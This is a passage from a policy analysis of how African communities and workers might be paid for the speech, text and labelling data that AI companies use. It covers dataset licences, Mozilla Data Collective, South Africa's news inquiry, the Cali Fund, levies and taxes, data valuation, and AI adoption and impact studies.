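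The projected total of 893 hours may come from a target for recruiting speakers rather than from the money available to pay them. The first eight speakers recorded 1.25 hours each on average, and the projected 700 speakers would produce 893 hours at almost the same rate. The paper also describes the growth from 10 to 893 hours as about 50-fold, but it is 89-fold, so there is probably a mistake in the calculation.

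Reinvested fees can still pay for useful work. A single $50,000 licence would fund another 50 hours at the cost assumed here. But the dataset can grow only as fast as customers pay for it, and reinvestment doesn't attract customers by itself.

### Sales so far

At the end of April 2026, more than a year after Rajab and colleagues published their projection, Lelapa AI's *Dataset Card for Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset (ViXSD)* still listed ten hours and eight speakers. It showed 18 downloads in the previous month. People who download the recordings must share their contact details, which discourages casual users but gives Lelapa AI a list of possible customers.

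There is no public evidence that either licence has yet brought money from a foreign company to an African community. Lelapa AI does not appear to have announced a paying customer, and the Maseno centre has announced neither a paying customer nor a benefit from any user in a rich country. There may have been private deals, and NOODL's first dataset came out only in December 2025.

Competition from free data explains much of this. When Rajab and colleagues wrote their paper, they could find only about 61 hours of public isiXhosa speech, so ten more had some value. Later in 2025, the South African project Swivuriso released enough isiXhosa speech under CC BY to train models on 250 hours. Vukosi Marivate, who led Swivuriso, also co-wrote the Esethu paper. Companies don't have much reason to pay for ten hours when they can get 250 for free, so a community's ability to charge depends on what other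 projects in its language give away.

### Catching a company that doesn't pay

Okorie and Omino admit that once a dataset is publicly available, its owners may be unable to find, let alone sue, people who break its licence terms. A speech model doesn't contain a list of the recordings it learned from, so if a company added ten hours of isiXhosa to thousands of hours of other speech, outsiders couldn't easily tell.

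Suing may not be worthwhile even if the owner has proof. If a licence would have cost $5,000 and a case against a foreign company costs $100,000, the owner loses money unless the court awards far more than the unpaid fee, and the company can guess this in advance. Okorie and Omino therefore propose that governments set and enforce a standard for AI developers who use other people's data, so that a small university centre would not have to police the industry alone.

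A licence may also give an owner less legal control than it seems to. A copyright licence sets conditions on acts that would otherwise infringe copyright, so if a court decided that training on a recording needed no permission, a company could ignore the conditions. Okorie and Omino point out that owners can also rely on contracts, confidentiality and technical locks. A contract binds a company that agreed to it even if copyright law allows the training, but it doesn't bind anyone who gets a copy from someone else without agreeing to the terms.

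Controlling the download is more effective than putting conditions on a file that anyone can take, because the owner knows who has the data and can ask for payment before handing it over. However, it also creates the delay and paperwork that open licences were invented to avoid.

### What Mozilla Data Collective adds

Mozilla Data Collective offers this kind of control to groups that couldn't set it up themselves. The Mozilla Foundation launched the platform in November 2025, after years of running Common Voice, which collects speech from volunteers. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) reports that communities which had contributed enthusiastically began to ask who benefited when AI companies used their recordings. Some still wanted their data to be fully open, while others wanted control or payment.

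Owners can therefore choose their own terms, including limits on where people may use the data or for what purpose. The platform reviews every organisation and dataset before accepting them. It hosts the Dholuo recordings and the other two NOODL collections. By May 2026 it had more than 190 organisations and over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026).

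Two features of Mozilla Data Collective help with enforcement. A dataset's owner can require people to request access, see who they are and why they want the data, and refuse. Each user also accepts the platform's *Terms of Service*, which describe themselves as a legally binding agreement and send disputes to arbitration instead of a jury trial. If a registered company breaks its promises, there is at least a record of what it downloaded and what it agreed to.

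In May the foundation said that owners would "soon" be able to set prices, but in June the payment system was not yet available, according to SiliconANGLE. Owners are to receive the whole licence fee, and buyers are to pay the platform another 5 per cent. For a $10,000 licence, a company would pay $10,500 and the community would get $10,000. That is a far larger share than Sama's labellers got of OpenAI's payments, although the community must cover its recording costs from it.

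The foundation has committed up to $10 million to Mozilla Data Collective, which would have to handle $200 million in licences to earn that much from its 5 per cent fee. If the platform raised its fee, communities would have less room to raise their own prices. If it closed, they would still own their data but would need another way to screen users and collect payment.

The platform can't make companies buy. It says its users include highly valued AI start-ups in Britain and Europe, but doesn't say how many of them have paid an African community. Its best chance of raising prices may be to let owners of similar datasets bargain together, which its founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, has described as one of its aims. If every group with Dholuo recordings charged, companies could no longer play one group off against another, but the CC0 recordings are already free to use.

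A community can also reserve commercial rights without writing a new licence. NaijaVoices, a Nigerian speech project, uses an ordinary Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use and asks companies to obtain a waiver, according to NaijaVoices' *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages*. This is similar to Esethu, but African firms are not automatically exempt. Meta named NaijaVoices as a partner when it released its Omnilingual speech model, so a large company will sometimes work with a group that keeps these rights. It is unclear what, if anything, Meta paid.

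## Payments set by governments: news, genetic data and proposed levies

A community that charges for its data has to find a company willing to buy it, but governments can require payment, even for data companies have already copied. South Africa's competition authority negotiated payments from Google to news publishers, and the countries in the UN's biodiversity treaty have asked companies, including AI firms, to pay for genetic data.

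### Why one seller gets so little

Suppose ten South African newspapers each own an archive of isiZulu articles, and all ten archives together would raise an AI company's earnings by $1 million. The archives cover many of the same events in similar language, so a company that already has nine would gain only $10,000 from the tenth. If each newspaper negotiates alone and the company expects the others to sell, none can get more than $10,000. The ten newspapers would receive at most $100,000 in total, and the company would keep at least $900,000.

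If the ten newspapers sell their archives only as a group, the company must buy all ten or none, and it would pay up to $1 million. If the group and the company each took half of that gain, each newspaper would receive $50,000.

Such a group is hard to form and keep together. Rivals that agree on a price usually break competition law, so publishers may need an exemption from the government. The company can also try to break up the group by offering generous terms to the owners of two or three archives and doing without the rest, because the first few archives are worth far more to it than the last.

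A levy can raise money without anyone withholding data. A government charges every company that meets a set definition and divides the money by a formula, so the levy can cover articles that a company has already scraped and recordings that their owners released under CC BY. But officials have to choose the rate and the recipients, and they may choose badly.

### South Africa's inquiry into news and platforms

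South Africa's Competition Commission opened its Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry in October 2023. According to the Commission's *Publication of the Final Report and Decision* (2025), the inquiry included search engines, social media, online advertising and generative AI, and extended to foreign companies whose business affects the South African economy. The Commission held public and closed hearings, demanded information from companies and surveyed consumers.

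Its final report came out on 13 November 2025. *Five key takeaways from the Competition Commission report into Big Tech* (Bird, 2025) quotes the main findings on AI. AI developers had already benefited from training on South African news, but this news was probably "a very small fraction of the total training dataset". They had little interest in paying South African publishers because they were making a handful of deals with large global media groups. The Commission expected chatbots to favour the sources their developers had paid for, which would send even fewer readers to South African sites. It thought that South African publishers might be too small to get deals individually, and that selling collectively might solve this.

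The remedies on training mostly help publishers opt out. An opt-out gives a publisher something to sell, because a company that wants the articles then has to ask for them. It doesn't affect models already trained on those articles, and a newspaper that opts out alone is in the same weak position as any one of the ten in the example. Opting out would be much more effective if many publishers did it and then sold access together. According to Bird, the Commission wants large technology companies to negotiate collectively with the news media, including over compensation for generative AI.

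A broad rule against scraping could also hurt African researchers. Masakhane's volunteers took the sentences in MasakhaNER from online news sites, and a university team may find it harder than Google would to get permission from dozens of publishers.

### What Google agreed to pay

In its provisional report of February 2025, the Commission had proposed that Google pay up to R500 million ($27 million) a year. It also called for either compensation from search, social media and AI companies or a media fund, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Beyond compensation*. Bird recalls that the provisional report also raised the possibility of a digital tax, but found no mention of it in the final report.

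Google eventually committed R688 million (about $37 million at the exchange rate the Press Council used), according to Bizcommunity's *MDPMI report released; Google commits R688m to SA media*. The two main parts, according to Bird, are a fund for digital news and "showcase" deals, in which Google pays national media, including the public broadcaster.

| Part of Google's commitment | Per year | Years | Total |
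|---|---|---|---|
| Digital News Transformation Fund, at first | R38m | 3 | R114m |
| The same fund, afterwards | R38m | 2 | R76m |
| Showcase deals with national media | R71m | 5 | R355m |
| Everything else in the package | | | R143m |
| Total | | | R688m |

Bird's wording is ambiguous, but the R114 million can't be an annual figure, because the listed parts would then add up to more than the whole package. If Google spreads the R688 million over five years, it will pay about R138 million a year, just over a quarter of the maximum in the provisional report.

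None of the parts Bird describes is a payment for training data. The Commission's case against Google rested mainly on its power over search and advertising. Microsoft and OpenAI are also subject to enforceable remedies, according to Accounting Academy's *Competition Commission final Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry (MDPMI) report*, but Bird mentions no sum that an AI developer must pay for articles it has used.

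Daily Maverick reported that the companies accepted the remedies in all but one case. The Commission found that social media platforms were throttling traffic to publishers. This weakens platforms' usual objection to such payments, which is that they already send publishers readers, who bring in advertising money. The objection is weaker still for chatbots, since people who get an answer from one often have no reason to open the article. AI developers can argue more convincingly that South African news made up very little of their training data, as the Commission itself found. A general model would probably write English just as well without that news, but it would contain much less information about a council election in Durban, and few other sources could fill that gap.

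Platforms can also threaten to drop news altogether. Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, and Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there. Google kept news on its services and agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. A country with a smaller advertising market than Canada's has less bargaining power with either company.

Markovitz, in *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report*, defends the settlement as pragmatic. Most of the agreed remedies took effect immediately. A court battle could have taken years, and newsrooms in financial crisis would have received nothing in the meantime. It is unclear how much Google has paid since then, or whether any AI company has made a deal with a group of South African publishers.

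News companies benefit directly. Other South Africans benefit if the money sustains reporting in languages that global media ignore. The Commission was particularly worried about community and vernacular outlets, which also produce some of the text from which future models could learn isiZulu or Tshivenda. But the showcase deals, which make up more than half of the package, go to national media.

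### The Cali Fund's terms

Biologists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in open databases. The biodiversity treaty calls these records digital sequence information. A company can use a sequence to develop a medicine or a crop without visiting the country where the organism lives, much as an AI company can train on WAXAL without contacting a Ghanaian speaker.

In November 2024, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Cali, Colombia, and created a fund to collect money from companies that profit from genetic sequence data. The convention's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) lists who should pay, among them drug, cosmetics, biotechnology and plant-breeding companies and providers of technical services related to genetic data, "including artificial intelligence". Public databases, universities and public research institutes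 don't have to pay.

A company should contribute if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested contribution is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. In return, the company gets a certificate that it has met its obligations under the scheme for that year. The fund's main attraction as a model for AI is that payments don't depend on working out which sequence led to which product. An AI scheme would face a similar problem, because nobody can easily tell which recordings improved a speech model.

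At least half the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities, and the rest mainly supports conservation and research in developing countries. Their share can reach the communities through their own institutions or through government authorities, and the rule applies only "where appropriate" and subject to national law. A government could use either condition to keep control of the money.

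### Voluntary payment in practice

The fund opened in February 2025. Its designers had mentioned the possibility of $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025 it had one contributor, the British company TierraViva AI, which had paid $1,000, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). By October 2026 two more companies had joined and the total was $7,085, with another $3,571 pledged, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

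The largest contribution so far is $5,000. At the suggested rate of 0.1% of revenue, a company at the $50 million sales threshold would pay $50,000. Raising $1 billion a year would require full payment from companies with a combined annual revenue of $1 trillion.

Companies hold back payments partly because their competitors do. The policy analyst Juliette Landry told The Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should contribute if its rivals don't. Members of the treaty may pass laws to encourage payment, but another adviser said that no country had such a law or was even discussing one. Companies also worry about how recipients will spend the money and about paying twice, once to the fund and again under a national law.

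*How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and said that the fund's designers had set them without any rational analysis. The federation wanted each company to choose its own contribution. Its criticism of the analysis is reasonable, because the treaty's members suggested the rates in the same decision that ordered a study of them. But the rates are already voluntary, and nearly all companies have chosen to contribute nothing. By contrast, the Mongabay commentary *UN biodiversity Decision 16/2 is unencumbered by economic thinking* (2025) calls the percentages "infinitesimal".

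The members had planned to settle the thresholds and rates at their October 2026 summit in Yerevan. The president's draft for that meeting, also titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, instead reaffirmed the suggested rates and set up a working group to report to the following summit. It allowed early payouts only if the fund first reached $150 million. According to *COP17* (Chandrasekhar, Dunne and colleagues, 2026), countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan and will next meet in Quito in 2028.

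In South Africa, a national regulator with legal powers obtained a commitment from one company, Google, worth over 5,000 times what the Cali Fund had collected worldwide. Google will pay in instalments, and a commitment is worth less than cash, but the gap remains very large even after allowing for both.

### OpenAI at the Cali Fund's rate

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. At 0.1 per cent of that revenue, the company would pay $50 million a year, of which at least $25 million should support indigenous peoples and local communities.

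OpenAI doesn't owe this money because the fund is voluntary, and a company that makes no direct or indirect use of genetic data isn't expected to contribute. What counts as indirect use is unsettled, and the draft for Yerevan included a request for views from governments and others. Training a chatbot on thousands of biology papers might count. Under the profit rate, OpenAI's contribution would also be zero, because the company loses money. The treaty's members did not specify which rate a company should use, but according to the Mongabay commentary it is presumably whichever comes to less.

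The $50 million also doesn't measure what African data is worth to OpenAI, because the rate depends on the size of the company. The payment would be the same whether OpenAI had trained on every public recording in Hausa or on none. Africans would receive only part of it, because the Cali Fund serves developing countries everywhere.

The example shows that a tiny percentage of a large company's revenue is a large sum by the standards of African language research. AfriVoices-KE paid its speakers $16 per accepted hour. At that rate, $50 million would cover speakers' fees for about three million hours of speech, over 200 times as much as WAXAL contains.

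A fund for language data would need its own formula for dividing the money. The Yerevan draft divides most of the countries' half of the Cali Fund according to a biodiversity index. If a language fund paid by number of speakers, most of the money would go to languages such as Hausa and Swahili, which already attract the most commercial interest. Paying more for languages with little data would help Fon and Ikposo, but it would also give more to governments that had neglected their languages than to those that had paid to record them.

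### Who would collect and who would receive

Four kinds of proposal could bring Africans a return from AI companies without relying on individual sales.

| Proposal | Who collects | Who receives |
|---|---|---|
| Common levy through the African Union | Each country's tax authority | A shared fund, then projects in member countries |
| Digital services tax | The national tax authority | The national treasury |
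| Data dividend | A government or public fund | Individuals, usually in equal shares |
| Computing power or training | Nobody, because companies supply it directly | Universities, start-ups or ministries |

The African Union could bargain on behalf of its member countries, as a sales group would for the ten newspapers. A company can easily ignore one small country but would find it harder to give up the whole continent. The union's *Data Policy Framework* (2022) recommends that members align their data rules, and its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) calls for African datasets, computing infrastructure and skills, but neither puts a charge on foreign firms.

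The union can't tax companies itself, so it would depend on its members to collect a levy. In 2016 African leaders agreed to fund the union with a levy of 0.2 per cent on eligible imports, but years later most members had still not put it into effect. They would have another reason to hold back from an AI levy, because a country that stayed out could offer companies a cheaper base for their African business. Many governments would also struggle to check what data companies had taken. Salami cites a 2023 count in which 18 of Africa's 54 countries had no data protection law.

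### Taxes on digital sales

Several African governments already tax foreign digital companies. Kenya introduced a digital service tax of 1.5 per cent in 2021 and replaced it in December 2024 with a tax equal to 3 per cent of a foreign company's Kenyan sales. This rate comes from applying a 30 per cent tax to an assumed profit of 10 per cent of sales. An AI company that sold $20 million of subscriptions in Kenya would owe $600,000.

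This kind of tax is comparatively easy to run because it depends only on sales, but that also makes it a poor way to pay for contributions of training data. A company that trained on Kenyan recordings and sold its product only in Europe would owe Kenya nothing. A Chinese developer that gave its model away would also owe nothing, however many Kenyans used it. Benin, where people speak Fon, would collect little because few people there can afford a subscription.

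Evasion is a problem wherever a company has no office, because the tax authority has to rely on the company to report its sales or trace payments through banks and card networks. Companies that pay the tax can pass the cost on to customers. Google has added surcharges to advertisers' bills in several countries with such taxes, so part of the burden falls on local businesses.

The United States treats taxes of this kind as discrimination against its companies. Canada abandoned its 3 per cent tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. African exporters of clothing or fruit could lose more from a US tariff than their government gained from the tax. If Americans buy $500 million of a country's exports a year and a new tariff reduces that by 5 per cent, exporters lose $25 million in sales, over forty times the $600,000 in the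 example.

Such a tax does not direct the money to the people who supplied data. A treasury may spend it on schools that teach in minority languages or on something unrelated, such as government cars. South Africa's settlement avoids this problem by naming news organisations as the recipients, though it then matters who runs the fund.

### Cash for everyone

A data dividend would pay people directly. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, proposed one in 2019, arguing that consumers should share in the wealth that companies make from their data. The usual model is Alaska, which pays every resident a yearly sum from a fund built on oil revenue.

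Alaska has large oil revenues to share among fewer than a million people. Dividing the $50 million from the OpenAI example equally among Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people would give each about 3 cents, less than the cost of sending it. Limiting the dividend to 10,000 people who had recorded speech or labelled text would give each $5,000, but it would require a list of those eligible. Volunteers who worked under a pseudonym and annotators whose platform had closed their accounts might be unable to prove what they did. A government that controlled the list could add its supporters or leave out a region that had voted for the opposition.

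A dividend has one advantage over a tax that goes to the treasury, which is that people notice when a promised payment doesn't arrive but may never learn that a ministry has misspent tax revenue.

### Payment in computing power or training

African researchers often need computers more than cash, as the University of Ghana's team did for its Ewe recordings. The Cali decision allows for such help. It asks all users of genetic data, including those too small to owe money, to share skills and technology based on needs the recipients identify.

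Sajjad (2025), in *Securing US AI Supply Chains*, proposes that the US government require American technology companies to disclose their AI investments, such as research centres and training, in the countries that supply their annotators. Sajjad argues that this is in America's interest because governments that feel exploited may stop data from leaving or turn to China. The proposal requires only disclosure, so a company could comply by reporting a very small investment. It also depends on an administration that, as Sajjad notes, withdrew its predecessor's ethical standards for AI in 2025.

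Payment in kind is hard to value. Suppose a company gives a university cloud credits with a list price of $1 million, valid for one year. The gift costs the company only $200,000 because it runs on machines that would otherwise be idle at night. The university has only two people who can train large models, and they use $300,000 of the credits before the rest expire. The company can still announce a $1 million contribution. The researchers have also built their software around the company's cloud, so they will probably pay to keep using it after the credits expire.

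Training courses have a similar weakness if they teach people mainly to use the sponsor's products. They can also make it easier for foreign companies to recruit the best graduates, which benefits the graduates but takes them away from their universities.

Governments can divert equipment as well as money. Zimbabwe's deal with CloudWalk provided surveillance technology as payment. A university is partly protected from both the company and the ministry if it can choose its own supplier, keep the machines and publish how it uses them. A cash grant tied to computing would give it most of that protection, but would cost the company more than lending idle machines.

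## How much the contributions are worth and what comes back to Africa

To set a fair levy, a government would need to know how much African contributions add to AI companies' earnings. Nobody knows that amount, but enough related figures are public to estimate roughly how large it could be and to compare it with what Africans gain by using AI.

### The money in training data

AI developers spend over $10 billion a year on training data, according to rough estimates from investors and industry insiders in *Feeding the machine*. About five companies account for most of this spending.

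Some of that money goes to Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to write and grade training examples. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, put Mercor's revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion at the end of October 2026. About 91 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from companies that build large AI models, according to Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

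| Item | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, November 2026 | $50 billion |
| AI developers' spending on training data | over $10 billion |
| Mercor's revenue, October 2026 | $3 billion |
| Mercor's payments to contractors, August 2026 | $1.5 billion |
| Chinese developers' spending with US data firms | $0.5 billion |

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. The labellers who worked for OpenAI at Sama took home $12 to $13 for a nine-hour shift. Some experts earn far more than Mercor's average, and recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

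Mercor's contractors also keep a much larger share of what the client pays, about two-thirds according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, while Sama's labellers took home 11 or 12 per cent. The comparison overstates the difference, because Mercor's contractors pay their own tax and supply their own computers. A lawyer working for Mercor can also turn down a bad offer and go back to practising law. The contractors' share may shrink, however, as Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 per cent in 2030, which would leave them at most 44 per cent.

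### The missing figures

No one has counted Africa's annotators or added up their pay. If 100,000 annotators earn an average of $200 a month, they receive $240 million a year, or 2.4 per cent of the $10 billion. At the same average pay, 20,000 annotators would receive $48 million and 500,000 would receive $1.2 billion. The average could also be well below $200. Flamman's *Bakom AI-miraklet sitter Boris i mörkret* describes a man in an internet café in Cameroon who labels cars and pedestrians and can earn less than a dollar for four hours' work.

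The share of African languages in web text used for training is easier to estimate. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, classifies a little over 40 per cent of its recent pages as English and roughly 0.01 per cent as Swahili. Most other African languages have smaller shares. These figures understate how much Africans have written, because a Nigerian newspaper counts as English and a Senegalese one as French. Leading developers filter the archive and add other material, and they don't publish the final mixture.

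If OpenAI paid out its entire revenue in proportion to those shares, Swahili pages would earn $5 million a year, or a few cents per speaker, so even a generous formula based on page counts would pay little.

Even full access to every company's accounts would not settle how to divide the gains. If a model earns $100 million and needs both data and computing power to earn anything, removing either one would lose the full $100 million. Crediting each with that amount would allocate $200 million, twice what there is to share. Any formula for dividing the $100 million rests on a view about what is fair. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists data's contribution to production among the field's open problems. According to the same paper, a dataset's value depends on what else the buyer has, so a dataset has no single value.

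Profit is also hard to apportion. Social Europe published the claim that African digital workers earn "only a tiny fraction of the profits generated from their labour". This is probably true of Meta and Google, which make large profits overall, but OpenAI loses money. According to *Feeding the machine*, data vendors are among the few AI companies that make a profit. Much of the gain from AI has so far gone to chipmakers, well-paid staff and investors whose shares have risen in value.

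### Average and marginal value

Defenders of low payments can argue that AI companies would lose little if African data disappeared. This argument is about marginal value, which is how much one more batch of data improves a system or increases its profits.

Suppose a company uses 1,000 similar batches of labelled images to build a product that earns $100 million. With just the first 500 batches, the product would have earned $90 million, and with the first 960, $99.9 million. The last batch adds $2,000. Annotators in Nairobi made 40 of the 1,000 batches, and a firm in another country offers equally good ones for $1,000 each.

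| Way of valuing the 40 Kenyan batches | Value |
|---|---|
| Equal share of the product's earnings | $4,000,000 |
| Loss if the company had to do without them | $100,000 |
| Cost of buying 40 batches from the other firm | $40,000 |

The average batch of data is worth $100,000 to the company, but the last batch is worth only $2,000. The company won't pay the average value for any particular batch, because it can do without that batch. It won't pay even $2,000 if another seller charges $1,000.

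There is good evidence that much training data is dispensable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1 Research Development* (2026) describes a small model that matched one almost 90 times its size on several tests after its developers removed duplicates and low-quality material from its training data.

The argument explains low prices better than it justifies them. If the company paid the marginal value of $2,000 for each of the 1,000 batches, it would spend $2 million in total, and it would have no product without that data. The company can replace any one supplier, including an American one, but it can't replace all of them, so the ten newspapers could get much more by selling together.

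*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write all the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 from scratch. The estimates are 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. No company would have paid that much, so the estimate can't serve as a price, but it does show how heavily these companies depend on text that other people wrote and that they mostly got for free.

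Buyers pay more for data that is useful and hard to find, even if it makes up a small share of the total. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for some single records of how a person used software, and around 10,000 yuan for a recording of a complete work task. Sama got 56 cents for each image it collected for OpenAI.

Contributors are also usually paid only once. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists one-off pricing as a cause of unequal deals, along with weak bargaining power and poor records of where data came from. A speaker who sells a recording for a single payment gets nothing more if it later proves valuable.

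### English labels and African speech

English-language annotation serves a large and rich market, but platforms such as Remotasks can move the work to another country. Competition with workers in other poor countries therefore sets Kenyan annotators' pay, however valuable the product is.

A company can get speech in Fon or Hausa only from people who speak the language. But the company's extra income from a Fon voice assistant comes mostly from Fon speakers, and few of them can afford a subscription. The next table assumes that 10 per cent of speakers use AI, and that 2 per cent of those users would pay $24 a year for a system that understood their language well.

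| | Hausa | Fon |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 80,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| AI users | 8,000,000 | 200,000 |
| New subscribers | 160,000 | 4,000 |
| Extra income per year | $3,840,000 | $96,000 |

If recording, transcribing and checking an hour of speech costs $1,000, 100 hours would cost $100,000. The Hausa system would earn that back in ten days and the Fon system in just over a year, not counting the cost of training or running either system. A company that cared only about subscription revenue would record Hausa first and might never record Fon.

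Hausa speakers can't capture all of that $3.84 million because, although no other language can replace Hausa, a company can replace any one speaker with another. Free datasets such as WAXAL further reduce the price speakers can charge.

Companies have other reasons to support African languages, such as advertising, government contracts and the hope that today's poor users will be richer in ten years. But market prices are still a poor guide to how much good the data does. A mother in rural Benin might highly value medical advice in Fon but be unable to pay $2 a month for it. This gap between usefulness and ability to pay is the best argument for charities and governments to fund this work.

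African knowledge can also matter when the data is in English. In AfricaNewsAnalysis' *Enterprising tech founders are turning AI into a jobs bonanza* (2026), Joe Karanja, a software engineer who works in data annotation, says that imported farming software wouldn't account for Kenyan practices. People who can correct such mistakes are harder to replace than people who draw boxes around cars, though buyers will again pay according to the size of the Kenyan market.

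### How many Africans use AI

The best international comparison is Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used generative AI. These are its figures for early 2026.

| Place | Share who used AI |
|---|---|
| United States | 31.3% |
| South Africa | 23.1% |
| Global South, average | 15.4% |
| Egypt | 14.8% |
| Morocco | 11.7% |
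| Kenya | 8.7% |
| Rwanda | 7.2% |

Nigeria is missing from this table because Microsoft doesn't seem to have measured it. The company lists Nigeria at 10.1 per cent, the same as 11 other West African countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft uses the regional average for countries where it has too little data. Of the 46 African countries listed, 29 share their figures with neighbours in this way. They include Ethiopia, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so there is no real measurement for most of the continent's largest populations.

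The other figures are uncertain too. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from activity on Microsoft's products and scales it up to account for phones and other devices. Many Africans go online only by phone, so its figures for Africa depend heavily on that adjustment. A 2025 survey by the research company GWI found that 42 per cent of Kenyan internet users had used ChatGPT in the past month, among the highest shares in the world. Only about half of Kenyans are online, and online surveys tend to reach educated city dwellers. Even allowing for this, the true figure for Kenya could easily be twice Microsoft's.

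Microsoft warns that the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is growing. By the second quarter of 2026, 28.8 per cent of people in the Global North used AI, compared with 16.2 per cent in the South, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026). The gap was 12.6 percentage points, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025. However, use grew by about a quarter in both groups over that time, so the North's share stayed at nearly 1.8 times the South's.

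Many people in the Global South lack what they need to use AI. Microsoft estimates that 89 per cent of people there have electricity, 66 per cent have internet access and 48 per cent have basic digital skills. Sub-Saharan Africa is below the average for electricity and internet access.

### Quality and price in African languages

AI systems work better in African languages than they used to, but still worse than in European ones. OpenAI had human translators put a set of school and professional exam questions into 14 languages. GPT-5, which the company released in August 2025, answered about 91 per cent correctly in Spanish, 88 per cent in Swahili and 81 per cent in Yoruba. Swahili and Yoruba are among the best-supported African languages. Speech recognition is further behind, as the high error rates on WAXAL showed.

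Language also affects the price. Developers charge by the token, and a system that learned its tokens mainly from English splits words in African languages into more tokens. If a reply takes 100 tokens in English and 250 in Yoruba, a Nigerian start-up pays two and a half times as much to send it in Yoruba.

Falling prices have far outweighed this surcharge. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. At the later price, the 250-token reply in Yoruba costs less than a hundredth of what the English reply cost two years earlier.

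A consumer AI subscription at $20 a month is still expensive in Kenya, where GDP per person is only around $200 a month and the subscription would take about a tenth of it. Most Africans who use AI therefore rely on free versions, which usually have stricter limits, and companies may use their conversations for further training. A student in Lagos who corrects a chatbot's Yoruba may be giving the company more training data in exchange for the service.

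### Effects on health, business and school

Some of the best evidence that AI helps Africans comes from Nairobi, where Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt better, so the study didn't establish that the tool improved their health. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, helped run the study.

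The results for earnings are less encouraging. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random half of 640 Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to their revenue and profits. Owners who were already doing well did 15 to 20 per cent better, while struggling owners did 8 to 10 per cent worse. The researchers suspected that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems. If this pattern is common, AI could raise Africans' average income and still leave the poorest behind.

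In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) studied six weeks of after-school English lessons with Microsoft's Copilot in Nigeria's Edo State. The pupils' test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of roughly 62 per cent of the comparison group. But the comparison group had no after-school lessons, and teachers supervised the sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching.

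Farmers are using AI advice a lot, but there is little proof that it benefits them. Farmer.Chat, an AI adviser used in Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia and India, had answered over 300,000 questions by late 2024, but that isn't evidence that harvests improved. Older trials give a rough idea of what to expect. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019) combined studies of farming advice sent to phones in Africa and India, mostly as simple text messages, and found that yields rose by 4 per cent. An AI system may help more because it can answer a farmer's own questions, but it can also make things up.

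### Whether using AI counts as a return

Small benefits to many users can add up to more than all the wages from annotation. Africa has about 850 million people aged 15 to 64. If 10 per cent of them use AI, a benefit of just under $3 a year to each of those 85 million people would match the $240 million that 100,000 annotators might earn. Americans seem to value AI far more highly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) estimates that US consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. There seems to be no such estimate for any African country. Incomes are much lower there, so people would be willing to pay less for the same help.

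Most of this benefit is weak evidence that contributors got a fair deal. A Nairobi clinic could have used GPT-4o even if Kenyans had not labelled text for OpenAI, because OpenAI could have bought the labels elsewhere. The people who benefit are also mostly not the ones who did the work, so a shopkeeper's better advertisements don't compensate an annotator who has recurring visions of abuse.

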